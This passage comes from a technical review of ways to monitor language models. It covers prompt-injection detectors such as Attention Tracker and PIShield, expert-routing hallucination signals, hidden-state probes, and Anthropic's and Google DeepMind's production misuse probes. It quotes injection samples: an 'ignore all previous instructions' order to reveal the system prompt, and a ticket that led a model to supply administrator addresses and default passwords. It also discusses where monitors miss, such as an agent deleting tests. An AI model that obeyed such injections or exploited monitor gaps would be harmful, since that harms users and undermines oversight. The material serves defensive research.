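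In *Beyond K/V Caches*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) converted the stored memory of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 for use by the 27-billion-parameter version, then measured how far the larger model's predictions on ordinary text were from normal. The error was 0.593. Replacing the converted recurrent states with the larger model's own cut it to 0.101, while replacing the KV caches cut it only to 0.335. Recurrent states may be harder to convert, which may explain some of the difference, but the result shows that errors in the states can change what the model writes even when the KV cache is the same.

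Reading a single attention layer is even riskier in models that look things up in several places. In the 7-billion-parameter Granite, which has two readers, transplanting the block before the first reader put 0.80 of that reader's attention on the wrong entry. The model's answer changed only 3–6% of the time, because the second reader still had the right query. In Qwen3.5-27B, no single block could redirect the answer. Transplanting five blocks together redirected 98% of answers, but removing those five blocks left accuracy at 1.00.

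These tests are causal, so they are stronger evidence than a correlation between attention and correct answers. But the task is artificial. Every key and value is a single token, the prompts are short, and the answer always appears word for word in the dictionary. A summary draws on many passages at once and may not have one decisive query. The experiments also required eager attention.

### Attention Tracker on a hybrid model

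The row that matters in the dictionary task, that of the last prompt token, is also the row that Attention Tracker reads. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested the method on a hybrid in October 2026. Their models were Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in which only 10 of 40 layers have attention maps, and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, in which they read all 30 attention layers. They compared it with four methods that use hidden states:

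- PIShield trains a probe on the last prompt token to separate clean prompts from injected ones.
- The exposure probe of Dong and colleagues reads the hidden state just before the answer begins. Its training data were runs of agents, labelled by whether the latest tool result contained an injection.
- Role Confusion measures how closely the model represents untrusted text as if it were a system message.
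- J-Lens translates hidden states into words and looks for ones like "injection" and "fraud". It also uses the first tokens of the answer, so it can't block an attack before the model starts writing.

Each model received 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts in the same template, with a trusted task followed by external content. GPT-5.6 Luna, a language model from OpenAI, judged from each response whether the attack had worked. The attacks succeeded 800 times on Qwen and 569 times on Gemma. The table gives the AUROC for separating each group of attacks from the harmless prompts.

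| Method | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role Confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker was the best method for detecting attacks that worked, and PIShield was the best for those that failed. With both groups combined, Attention Tracker had an AUROC of 0.794 on Qwen, behind the exposure probe at 0.836, and 0.707 on Gemma, behind PIShield at 0.935. The combined AUROC depends on the share of attacks that succeed. If 5% of the attacks on Qwen had worked, Attention Tracker's would have been about 0.70.

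Gupta and Tembey explain the pattern by what each method measures. To obey an injected command, the model has to draw on the untrusted text when it starts its answer, and Attention Tracker measures that directly. PIShield is trained to detect whether an injection is present, and obvious injections are easy for it to detect and easy for the model to refuse. In one failed attack, meeting notes ended with an order to "ignore all previous instructions" and reveal the system prompt, and Qwen refused. In a successful attack, a support ticket about travel expenses contained an "internal note" with a request for administrator addresses, and Qwen supplied likely addresses and default passwords.

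The wording of the attacks could account for part of the gap. The researchers replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that had succeeded. Each strengthened version added a sentence telling the model to treat the embedded instruction as the controlling request. These versions make up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma, so a method could score well on those attacks by reacting to the added sentence. But they make up only 7% on Qwen, where Attention Tracker's advantage on successful attacks was just as large, so the added sentence can't explain the whole gap.

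The results also don't show that only attention can reveal a successful attack. Without attention maps, the exposure probe came within 0.03 of Attention Tracker on Gemma and within 0.08 on Qwen. Gupta and Tembey also cite BASIS, a study that trained probes on prompts before the model answered. Its probe for the presence of an injection had an AUROC of only 0.707 when predicting which attacks would succeed, while a probe trained on whether attacks succeeded reached 0.953.

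A quarter of the layers was enough, which is encouraging for hybrids. The usual selection procedure found 19 suitable heads in Qwen's ten attention layers, more than the 12 it found in Gemma's 30. But Attention Tracker was the only one of the five methods that required eager attention. The other four could use optimized attention, so an operator could add them to a server with less disruption.

The test was also easier than real agent work. Each prompt was a single message with a clear boundary between the task and the external content, and the researchers knew which tokens belonged to each. This may explain why Attention Tracker did so much better here than in Kawasaki and Lee's test on AgentDojo. An attack could also take effect through a hybrid's recurrent state, for example if the model stored a command there early in a long session and no longer needed attention to retrieve it. This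 is less likely in a prompt with one short document, so the AUROC of 0.949 on Qwen may not hold in longer sessions.

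## What can expert routing reveal in mixture-of-experts models?

Expert routing shows which of a model's weights processed a token. It doesn't show which earlier tokens the model drew on, so it can't replace an attention map. It may still contain separate signs of hallucination. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, a layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one. A small router sends each token through a few of them.

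An MoE model can still have attention maps, because experts replace only the feed-forward part of a layer. Both models in Gupta and Tembey's test of Attention Tracker are MoE models with attention maps. Most of the Qwen model's layers have no attention maps because those layers are recurrent, not because they have experts.

The router reads a token's hidden state after the attention or recurrent step, so earlier text affects which experts it selects. But its output is a list of experts, and the list doesn't show which earlier tokens influenced the selection.

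### From router scores to signals

The router multiplies the hidden state h by a learned matrix W with one row per expert, then applies a softmax:

g = softmax(W h)

The layer keeps the k experts with the largest weights and adds up their outputs:

output = Σ g(i) × E(i, h), over the k selected experts

Here E(i, h) is the output of expert i. Some models rescale the selected weights so that they sum to one. Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-MoE-16B do not, according to the model list in *SafeStart* (2026), a paper on how running MoE models with fewer active experts reduces their safety.

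Suppose a layer has four experts and k is 2. The router gives a token scores of 1.39, 0.69, 0 and 0. Their exponentials are 4, 2, 1 and 1, so the weights are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, and the layer runs experts 1 and 2. Router entropy measures how undecided the router was:

−Σ g log g = 0.347 + 0.347 + 0.260 + 0.260 = 1.21

The maximum entropy for four experts is log 4, or 1.39. A router that put 0.97 on one expert and 0.01 on each of the others would have an entropy of 0.17.

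In *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026) describe a hallucination detector called InnerExpert, which uses router entropy and five other routing signals. They reason that high entropy, where the router spreads probability more evenly across experts, may indicate a gap in the model's knowledge. They also draw on earlier work in computer vision, where disagreement between experts tracked this kind of uncertainty. But entropy may also be high because several experts are equally suitable.

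Expert usage describes the whole answer so far. InnerExpert adds up the weights of the selected experts over all generated tokens and rescales the totals to sum to one. Suppose the totals so far are 0.5, 0.25, 0 and 0, and the next token has weights of 0.125, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The layer selects experts 2 and 3, so the totals become 0.5, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, which gives usage shares of 0.33, 0.50, 0.17 and 0. The effective number of experts is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, here 2.57. Gini impurity is one minus the same sum, or 0.61.

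Expert similarity measures whether the selected experts agree. For every ordered pair of selected experts, including each expert with itself, it multiplies their two weights by the cosine similarity of their outputs, then sums the results. If the first token's two experts, with weights of 0.5 and 0.25, have a cosine similarity of 0.2, the score is 0.25 + 0.0625 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.2, or about 0.36. Two experts with weights of 0.3 each and identical outputs would also score 0.36. Unless the model rescales the selected weights, the score therefore depends on both the experts' agreement and the router's confidence.

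The sixth signal, the expert hidden score, measures how varied each selected expert's outputs have been over the answer.

Router entropy and usage require very little data. Gemma 4 has 128 routed experts in each of 30 layers, so its router weights take about 7.7 KB per token at two bytes each, however long the text is. Expert similarity and the expert hidden score require the experts' separate outputs, which standard code adds together and discards. Fonseca and colleagues had to replace the code of every expert layer to save these outputs.

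### How well InnerExpert detects hallucinations

InnerExpert, from August 2026, combines the six routing signals with a hidden-state score and the diagonal of the attention map, both of which LLM-Check introduced earlier. Fonseca and colleagues tested it on OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 64 experts per layer, and on Gemma-4-26B. Both models run eight routed experts per token, and Gemma also has one shared expert that processes every token.

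The training data came from RealtimeQA, a collection of questions about current events, and covered January 2024 to December 2025. Each model answered 2,318 questions twice, once with reference evidence in the prompt and once without. Another language model, GLM-5.1, compared the answers with the evidence and marked the unsupported words, so that every token had a label. A classifier then learned to score each token from the signals, and each answer received the score of its highest-scoring token.

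The test sets were 365 RealtimeQA questions from January to June 2026 and 200 questions each from SQuAD, TruthfulQA, NQ-Open and FreshQA. With XGBoost, a classifier built from many small decision trees, the average AUROC per answer was 0.88 on OLMoE and 0.91 on Gemma, and the average per token was 0.74 and 0.75. Logistic regression did slightly better per token on OLMoE, at 0.76. The best single signals from outside the routing were the entropy of the output probabilities on OLMoE, at 0.64 per token, and LLM-Check's hidden-state score on Gemma, at 0.55 per token.

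No routing signal was strong on both models when used alone:

| Signal | Per answer, OLMoE | Per answer, Gemma 4 | Per token, OLMoE | Per token, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router entropy | 0.565 | 0.327 | 0.574 | 0.446 |
| Expert entropy | 0.613 | 0.884 | 0.574 | 0.591 |
| Gini impurity | 0.599 | 0.824 | 0.561 | 0.626 |
| Effective number of experts | 0.685 | 0.784 | 0.675 | 0.602 |
| Expert hidden score | 0.693 | 0.722 | 0.640 | 0.466 |
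| Expert similarity | 0.397 | 0.717 | 0.442 | 0.437 |
| InnerExpert with XGBoost | 0.882 | 0.912 | 0.736 | 0.753 |

Expert entropy is presumably the entropy of the usage shares. Router entropy scores well below chance at detecting hallucinations on Gemma because hallucinated answers tended to have more concentrated routing, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Gini impurity and the effective number of experts are calculated from the same sum, so they rank answers identically within one layer. Their different results probably come from how the study combined layers and tokens.

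A high AUROC did not always come with a high F1. XGBoost had the best AUROC on Gemma, but with a threshold chosen on the training data, its F1 was only 0.55 per answer and 0.28 per token. A small neural network using the same features reached 0.85 per answer and 0.68 per token.

Extracting the routing signals raised generation time on OLMoE from 1.15 to 2.83 seconds per 100 tokens, a factor of about 2.5, and doubled it on Gemma. With the rest of InnerExpert included, generation took about 3.1 times as long as normal on OLMoE and 2.5 times as long on Gemma. Memory use rose by only 3%. Fonseca and colleagues extracted all the routing signals together, so the overhead of extracting router entropy or usage alone is unknown. It could be much lower, since neither needs the experts' separate outputs.

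### How much of the result comes from routing?

The experiments don't isolate the contribution of routing, because they test each signal alone and then all signals together, but never the full classifier without its routing features. On OLMoE, LLM-Check's hidden-state score alone reached 0.817 without training. Part of the rise to 0.882 may come from training a classifier on that score and the attention diagonal, layer by layer.

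The closest comparison is HaluNet, a trained detector that uses hidden states and output probabilities but no routing. It scored 0.851 on OLMoE and 0.901 on Gemma, 0.03 and 0.01 below InnerExpert. The two detectors also differ in design, so even these small gaps may not be due to routing.

As tested, InnerExpert also needs part of the attention map. Of its 1,360 features on OLMoE, 256 come from the map's diagonal, one for each head. An operator could get those from a modified kernel, but not from a recurrent layer.

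Another problem is that the labels depend heavily on whether the prompt contains evidence. In Gemma's training data, the judge marked 85.4% of answers written without evidence as hallucinated, and 13.3% of those written with it. A detector using only whether the prompt contained evidence would have an AUROC of 0.86 on those answers and 0.80 on OLMoE's training data. The test sets are split evenly between prompts with and without evidence, so part of InnerExpert's score may come from recognizing which kind of prompt the model received, which the operator already knows. Separate results for the two kinds of prompt would show how large this effect is, but the paper doesn't give them.

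Answer length could have a similar effect, because a longer answer has more chances to use different experts. In the four-expert example, the effective number of experts rises from 1.8 after one token to 2.57 after two. In the paper's printed examples, Gemma often answers with a bare name or number when it has evidence and with a full sentence when it doesn't. Expert entropy scored 0.884 per answer on Gemma but only 0.591 per token, which would make sense if it mostly distinguished kinds of answer and did little to locate the wrong words.

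The OLMoE results also rest on few sound answers. The judge marked about 95% of OLMoE's answers to TruthfulQA, NQ-Open and FreshQA as hallucinated, leaving 19 to 22 sound ones out of 400 in each set. When one person checked 200 of the judge's training labels, that person agreed with 86.5% of them. Some of the judge's decisions were debatable. When asked which director had won an award, Gemma correctly answered "Greta Gerwig", but the judge marked this as a hallucination, apparently because the evidence mentioned only "the 'Barbie' director".

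### Do experts follow topic, syntax or something else?

A routing signal is easier to interpret if experts have consistent roles. In *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, Avinash (2026) found that 80 prompts could be sorted into code, mathematics, stories and factual questions from expert usage in OLMoE alone, with 92.5% accuracy compared with 25% for guessing. Expert usage was more similar between prompts of the same type (0.84 on average, where 1 means identical usage) than between prompts of different types (0.62).

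Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, studied three models, one of them also an OLMoE, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared the most heavily weighted experts across nine subject areas, from mathematics to law. The overlap between two areas averaged about 0.87, measured as the number of experts common to both divided by the number in either. They call the experts that recur across areas a standing committee.

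The two results may be compatible. Avinash's prompts differed in form as well as subject, and he counted experts over whole prompts and the first 32 generated tokens. To compare nine subject areas, Wang, Xu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and by default read the routing only at the last token, which is likely to be similar in every question. Routing may therefore depend on the form of a text at least as much as on its subject.

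In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect of form inside the experts. They ranked individual neurons, the units within an expert, by how much each contributed to the layer's output. Two samples of multiple-choice text shared 67% of their most important neurons on average, and two samples of free-form text shared 61%. A sample of each format shared only 35%, even when the content was of the same kind.

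In six models, samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of their top neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15–24%. But these neurons were spread over experts that also served other domains. Experts with an unusually large share of one domain's neurons did receive more of that domain's tokens, by 4 to 26 percentage points depending on the model. A monitor that records only which experts ran would therefore get a weaker signal of subject matter than one that records individual neurons.

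Studies of what individual experts do also disagree, partly because they measure different things. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) describe experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. They had a language model write a one-sentence description of each expert, based on passages where the expert's weighted output was largest. They used output size because a selected expert may still contribute almost nothing. For most experts, another model could use the description to recognize text that activated the expert, with an F1 above 0.8.

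Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, instead looked for the features of a text that best predict whether the router selects an expert, and sorted them by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert's 20 most predictive features fell into about 11 clusters on average. A single coherent topic would give 1 cluster, and random assignment would give about 17. An expert may therefore have one recognizable function where it contributes most, but the router also selects it for many unrelated reasons. A routing log records every selection, including those where the expert contributed little.

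### Why routing signals blur

Developers usually train the router to spread tokens evenly, because otherwise a few experts receive most of the tokens and the rest learn little. This load balancing can weaken the link between a token's topic and the experts that process it. If a training batch contains only mathematics, the router has to send mathematical tokens to every expert to keep the spread even. Lasy and colleagues argue that small batches with few topics have this effect.

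*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) gives a mathematical reason. Suppose every hidden state in a batch is a shared part μ plus a part specific to the token. The shared part pushes all tokens toward the same experts, which load balancing penalizes. Under simplifying assumptions, the paper proves that a router nearly minimizing this penalty gives μ almost the same score for every expert. Adding the same number to all four scores in the earlier example leaves the weights at 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, so μ has almost no effect on routing. If μ contains something a monitor needs, such as the subject of the conversation, the router's output won't reveal it.

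The router in gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, showed signs of this, suppressing the shared direction in deeper layers. Models that balance load across experts without a penalty term in the training loss did not show the same pattern.

Routing also doesn't show how much shared experts contribute to the output, because they process every token. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two shared experts, which should leave its routed experts free to specialize, but Wang, Xu and colleagues still found a standing committee among the routed experts.

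Expert usage is harder to estimate from short texts when a model has many experts. In Mixtral, an early open MoE model that selects two of eight experts, a 20-token answer gives 40 selections per layer, or five per expert on average. In a model that selects eight of 128 experts, the same answer gives 160 selections per layer, or 1.25 per expert, so many experts will have a count of zero by chance. The maximum router entropy also rises from log 8 (2.08) to log 128 (4.85), so an entropy threshold for one model may be meaningless for another.

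Having more experts to choose from may make each selection more informative. Herbst and colleagues found that experts were easier to describe in models that activate a smaller fraction of them. Their highest scores came from Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates eight of its 128 experts. This could help a classifier that uses information about which experts were selected, but it would not help one that uses only entropy or the effective number of experts.

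Serving settings can change the signals too. *SafeStart* tests DeepSeek-MoE-16B with five, four or three routed experts per token instead of the usual six. Using fewer experts directly changes usage and expert similarity, and it changes router entropy in later layers by altering their hidden states. An operator who reduces the number of active experts should therefore retest any routing monitor.

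### Detecting unsafe or off-task behaviour

Routing could probably reveal a large change of task, such as a customer-service assistant starting to write code. Avinash's four prompt categories differ by about that much. Routing is less likely to reveal a coding agent switching from fixing a bug to deleting the tests, because both involve code in the same format. Avinash studied only one model, with 20 prompts per category, and didn't test changes of task within a session.

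The evidence on harmful requests is even weaker. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) compared ten benign prompts with ten harmful ones. Mixtral has 256 combinations of layer and expert. The busiest 176 handled 80% of the routing for benign prompts, and the busiest 174 handled the same share for harmful ones. Most experts served both groups about equally, and the differences were small and spread across layers. With so few prompts, wording or subject could explain these differences.

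*SafeStart* notes in its review of earlier work that refusals depend partly on a few experts. Those experts might help a monitor recognize a refusal, but an operator usually cares more about harmful requests that the model does not refuse.

A monitor would also have to track expert usage during the answer, not just the prompt. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave Ling-mini, another MoE model, pairs of related prompts that produced nearly identical expert usage. During generation, usage stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and the prompt's routing did not predict which pairs would diverge. In its later layers, gpt-oss-20b used almost the same experts even for a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon, until it began to answer.

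Routing during the answer can vary for harmless reasons. The same researchers took solutions to 30 competition problems, written by language models, and ran them through three MoE models. Solutions to the same problem by two different writers shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, which was no more overlap than between one writer's solutions to different problems. Someone monitoring the routing could therefore mistake a change in style for a change of task.

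In the same study, router confidence fell when the words of a text were shuffled or reversed. This drop might help detect garbled input, but it may be less useful for fluent false statements or well-written malicious instructions, which are much closer to normal text.

The router computes its scores from the hidden state, so the scores contain no information that the hidden state lacks. A probe on the hidden state could in principle learn anything a routing monitor can, so the main advantage of routing is that there is less data to store and process. In Mixtral, the router reduces the 4,096 numbers in the hidden state to eight scores.

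Developers could try to make routing more informative during training. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) found that, on synthetic data, training objectives explicitly encouraging task-based routing matched experts to tasks much more clearly than standard training. An operator would have to train a finished model further to apply this, and a clear match between experts and tasks would still not distinguish safe from unsafe ways of doing a task.

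## How well do hidden states and output probabilities replace attention signals?

A classifier that uses hidden states detects hallucinations about as well as one that uses attention statistics, and it doesn't need an attention map. Combining hidden states with attention statistics sometimes helps. Output probabilities are even easier to obtain, but they are less effective on their own.

### Hidden states under any kernel

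Every layer passes one vector per token to the next. Even a fused kernel must write out the result that an attention layer adds to the hidden state, and recurrent layers and experts also return one vector per token. A monitor can therefore copy hidden states between layers without changing a kernel.

*Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (Miftakhova and Zaytsev, 2026) excludes state-space models from its method on the grounds that they don't expose hidden states in the required form. This seems too cautious. A Mamba layer returns a vector for each token just as an attention layer does, and one of the five models tested, Qwen3.5-9B, has 24 recurrent layers out of 32. The failed grammar probe in *Lost in State Space* read the recurrent state inside such a layer, not the vector the layer returns. Still, all five models tested have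 at least some attention layers.

### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a logistic regression on a hidden state h:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The vector w has one weight for each entry of h, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability of, for example, a hallucination. To train the probe, an engineer runs labelled texts through the frozen model, saves the hidden states from one or more layers, and adjusts w and b to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

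loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The label y is 1 for a hallucinated text and 0 for a sound one. Suppose h is (2, −1, 0.5), w is (0.8, 0.4, −0.6) and b is −0.5. The raw score is 1.6 − 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.4, so p is 0.60. If the text is hallucinated, the loss is 0.51. One training step adds a small multiple of (y − p)h to w and the same multiple of (y − p) to b. If the multiple is 0.1, w becomes (0.88, 0.36, −0.58) and b becomes −0.46, which raises p to 0.66 and lowers the loss to 0.42.

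Labels usually apply to a whole answer, so the probe also needs a rule for combining token scores. The simplest rule averages the raw scores over all tokens.

Running the probe takes one multiplication and one addition for each entry of the hidden state. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, calculates the total for a probe on all layers of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 entries per hidden state. This probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. The probe adds so little computation only if the operator can read the hidden states of the model that writes the answer. With a proxy model, the operator also has to run the proxy.

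### What attention adds to hidden states

The kernel study by Volodichev and colleagues also contains the most direct measurement of what a monitor loses without attention. Frozen Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters read a source text, a question and another model's answer. The researchers then trained logistic regressions on four sets of signals from the same run:

- Seven cheap attention features summarize up to 32 induction heads. They include entropy, the largest weight and the weight on the first token.
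- The sink features start from the largest sink scores of every head in every layer and compress them to 64 numbers.
- The hidden-state features are the mean and standard deviation of one middle layer over the answer's tokens, also compressed to 64 numbers.
- Nine output features describe the probabilities the proxy gave to the answer's tokens and their alternatives.

The table gives F1 for the 8-billion-parameter proxy on three benchmarks.

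| Signals | RAGTruth QA | HaluBench | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | 0.433 | 0.665 | 0.576 |
| Cheap attention features | 0.550 | 0.637 | 0.527 |
| Sink features | 0.592 | 0.768 | 0.656 |
| Hidden states | 0.557 | 0.742 | 0.670 |
| Hidden states and output probabilities | 0.533 | 0.754 | 0.647 |
| Hidden states and cheap attention features | 0.600 | 0.746 | 0.645 |
| Hidden states and sink features | 0.594 | 0.791 | 0.671 |

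Scores on RAGTruth QA are lower partly because only 160 of its 904 test answers contain hallucinations. Flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.30.

Adding attention features significantly raised F1 in six of 12 combinations of benchmark and proxy, and never significantly lowered it. That count overstates their value to an operator who already has hidden states, because two of the six gains were significant only when the detector started from output probabilities alone. In the other four combinations, attention features significantly improved a detector that used hidden states. The low-compute features did so on RAGTruth QA with the smallest and largest proxies, and the sink features on HaluBench with the two largest. The low-compute features brought no significant gain when the detector already had both hidden states and output probabilities. The researchers did not report adding the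 sink features to a detector that had both.

The test sets may have been too small to detect some real gains. The benchmarks each contain between 150 and 546 independent groups of test examples, and an increase of 0.040 on TRIVIA+ with the 4-billion-parameter proxy was not statistically significant.

The comparison may also understate how well hidden states work. The sink features of the largest proxy draw on 1,152 heads in 36 layers, while the hidden-state features come only from layer 18, which the researchers chose without testing others. Part of the rise from 0.742 to 0.791 on HaluBench could therefore come from reading more layers rather than from attention itself. When Cunningham and colleagues used probes to detect harmful requests, a probe that read all layers let through about 1.4% of attacks, and probes on fewer layers consistently did worse.

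Compression to 64 numbers is probably a smaller problem. Volodichev and colleagues tested sizes from 16 to 512 numbers, as well as no compression, on TRIVIA+ training data with the 4-billion-parameter proxy, and 64 gave the best result. They used the same setting for the other benchmarks and proxies without retesting it.

Detectors can also score well by picking up on the answer's wording. In HaluEval, one of HaluBench's sources, sound answers are mostly short names and hallucinated ones are long sentences, so answer length alone gives an AUROC of 0.970. After the researchers removed this pattern, a classifier given only the answer's words scored 0.663 on HaluBench. The low-compute attention features did no better with the largest proxy, at 0.660, while hidden states reached 0.846.

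*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) uses a harder comparison for agents. It tests whether the probe improves on a text-only monitor for AgentDojo that gets the same visible history as the probe, plus outcome forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter model.

Hidden states also contain information that the proxy's own verdicts don't reflect. When asked directly whether HaluBench answers were hallucinated, the smallest Qwen3 had an AUROC of 0.473, slightly worse than guessing. A probe on the same model's hidden states scored 0.792, though only the probe was trained on labelled data from the benchmark.

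### Output probabilities

At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. A monitor can treat low entropy in these probabilities as a sign of confidence, but the model can give a wrong name a probability of 0.98.

Output probabilities had a lower F1 than hidden states in all 12 combinations that Volodichev and colleagues tested. Adding output probabilities to hidden states changed F1 by between −0.03 and +0.06, with no consistent direction.

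Results for entropy vary widely between models. Miftakhova and Zaytsev used it to detect wrong answers to SQuAD questions, and it scored 79.5 (AUROC × 100) for Qwen3.5-9B but 50.8 for Llama-2-7B, which is close to chance.

*HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares entropy averaged over an answer's tokens with semantic entropy, which samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups. On Gemma-2-9B, semantic entropy scored 62.8 on HaluEval, against 54.9 for token entropy. On TriviaQA it scored hardly better, at 71.9 against 70.9, despite the extra answers it needs.

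Gradients, which measure how a small change in each of the model's parameters would affect its output, may reveal errors that output probabilities miss. *Grad Detect* (Kamat, Blake and Werness, 2026) reports an advantage of 3–8 percentage points over confidence-based methods, but its method requires a backward pass, which servers don't normally run.

### Attention probes

An attention probe replaces the plain average over tokens with a weighted average that it learns for itself. Despite the name, it needs no attention map. It has a single learned query q, which it compares with the stored hidden state of each token:

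α(j) = exp(q · h(j)) / Σ exp(q · h(i))

p = σ(w · Σ α(j) h(j) + b)

The weights α are positive and sum to one, like a row of an attention map, but they are part of the probe and have no effect on what the model computes.

Suppose a prompt has four tokens and only the third is informative. The products w · h are −1, −1, 4 and −1, and b is −1. A plain average gives a raw score of 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, or a probability of 0.32. If the products q · h are 0, 0, 3 and 0, the third token gets a weight of 0.87, which raises the raw score to 2.35 and the probability to 0.91.

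The probe can run during generation with little overhead. It keeps running totals of the numerator and denominator, as FlashAttention does, and updates them with each new token.

In June 2026, Miftakhova and Zaytsev used attention probes to predict, before the model started writing, whether its answer would be wrong. With this prediction, the operator can look up more evidence or send the question to a stronger model. Because a model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, they sampled ten answers to each question and used the share of wrong ones as the training label, which they call a soft target. If three answers were wrong, the label was 0.3.

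The table gives AUROC × 100 for the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B and for Llama-2-7B. NQ (Natural Questions) contains real search queries, and HotpotQA contains questions that require combining several facts.

| Method | Qwen3.5: SQuAD | NQ | HotpotQA | Llama-2: SQuAD | NQ | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output entropy, after the answer | 79.5 | 65.1 | 66.8 | 50.8 | 50.5 | 52.1 |
| Linear probe, before the answer | 70.3 | 63.9 | 58.8 | 64.0 | 61.5 | 59.6 |
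| Attention probe, before the answer | 85.2 | 79.0 | 74.8 | 73.9 | 72.9 | 60.1 |
| Attention probe with soft targets, before the answer | 85.7 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 77.0 | 74.1 | 65.5 |

With ordinary labels, the attention probe beat the linear probe in 14 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, all except Qwen2.5-3B on HotpotQA. The attention probe had no advantage on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. The linear probe used only the last layer, although the study found that intermediate layers were often the most informative, so a linear probe on a better layer might have narrowed the gap.

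This method worked well on Qwen3.5-9B, which has attention maps in only a quarter of its layers. All five models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the answers were short. Predicting errors before the model starts writing is harder for long answers, because many of those errors depend on what the model writes along the way.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept. HalluSAE uses a dictionary of 131,072 features for Gemma-2-9B, with about 30 active at a time. Chen and colleagues selected the 100 features that most favoured a wrong answer token over the correct one, then trained a logistic regression on them.

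Chen and colleagues' detector, which uses features from a sparse autoencoder, had an AUROC of 92.9 on HaluEval, the dataset it was trained on, and 80.4 on TriviaQA. SAPLMA, a probe on ordinary hidden states, scored 79.1 and 64.3. HaloScope, which also uses ordinary hidden states, came much closer on TriviaQA, at 78.9, so the sparse features may not be responsible for most of the improvement over SAPLMA on that dataset. Some of the features are easy to interpret, such as one that was active when the model replaced the correct year with 1993. But the method needs a sparse autoencoder for the monitored model, and Chen and colleagues tested only one model.

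### Probes in production

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both published details of production probes in January 2026. These probes are designed to detect misuse, such as requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, not hallucinations. The results show that probes can run on a live service, but they don't measure how well a hallucination probe would work there.

Anthropic's probe scores the conversation continuously as the model writes. The training labels apply to whole conversations, so if two conversations begin identically and only one later turns harmful, an ordinary loss pushes the probe towards 0.5 on the harmless opening. To counter this, Cunningham and colleagues average the raw scores over 16 tokens and weight the loss at each position by the exponential of that average. With averages of −3 in the opening and 2 later, the opening gets less than 1% of the weight. In use, the probe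 replaces the 16-token window with a moving average that requires storing only one number.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the conversation. The final score combines the two classifiers' scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe's. Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month in a shadow deployment, which processes live requests without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries. The system used about 40 times less computation than an earlier design in which a separate language model read every conversation.

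Testers spent roughly 1,700 hours trying to break the system that combines the probe and the second classifier, and found one serious vulnerability. On its own, the probe nearly matched the Haiku classifier on recorded attacks but flagged more harmless scientific questions. *Section 3*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic also uses probes to monitor that model for cyber misuse.

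*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting cyberattack requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best probes had about the same overall error as a prompted Gemini model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the 8% of requests the probes were least certain about to Gemini 2.5 Flash reduced the error further, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. The error measure gives a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, so a probe can have a low overall error and still miss many attacks.

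A server needs extra software to run such probes. vLLM processes tokens from many requests in one batch and rearranges them at every step, so a monitor has to work out which hidden state belongs to which user. *Undercurrent* (2026) provides this mapping. It also separates inline probes, which can stop an answer, from asynchronous ones, which only observe. When a prompt is reused, the KV cache contains its keys and values but no hidden states, so a probe that averages over the whole prompt must save its own running totals along with the cache.

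### How probes fail on unfamiliar text

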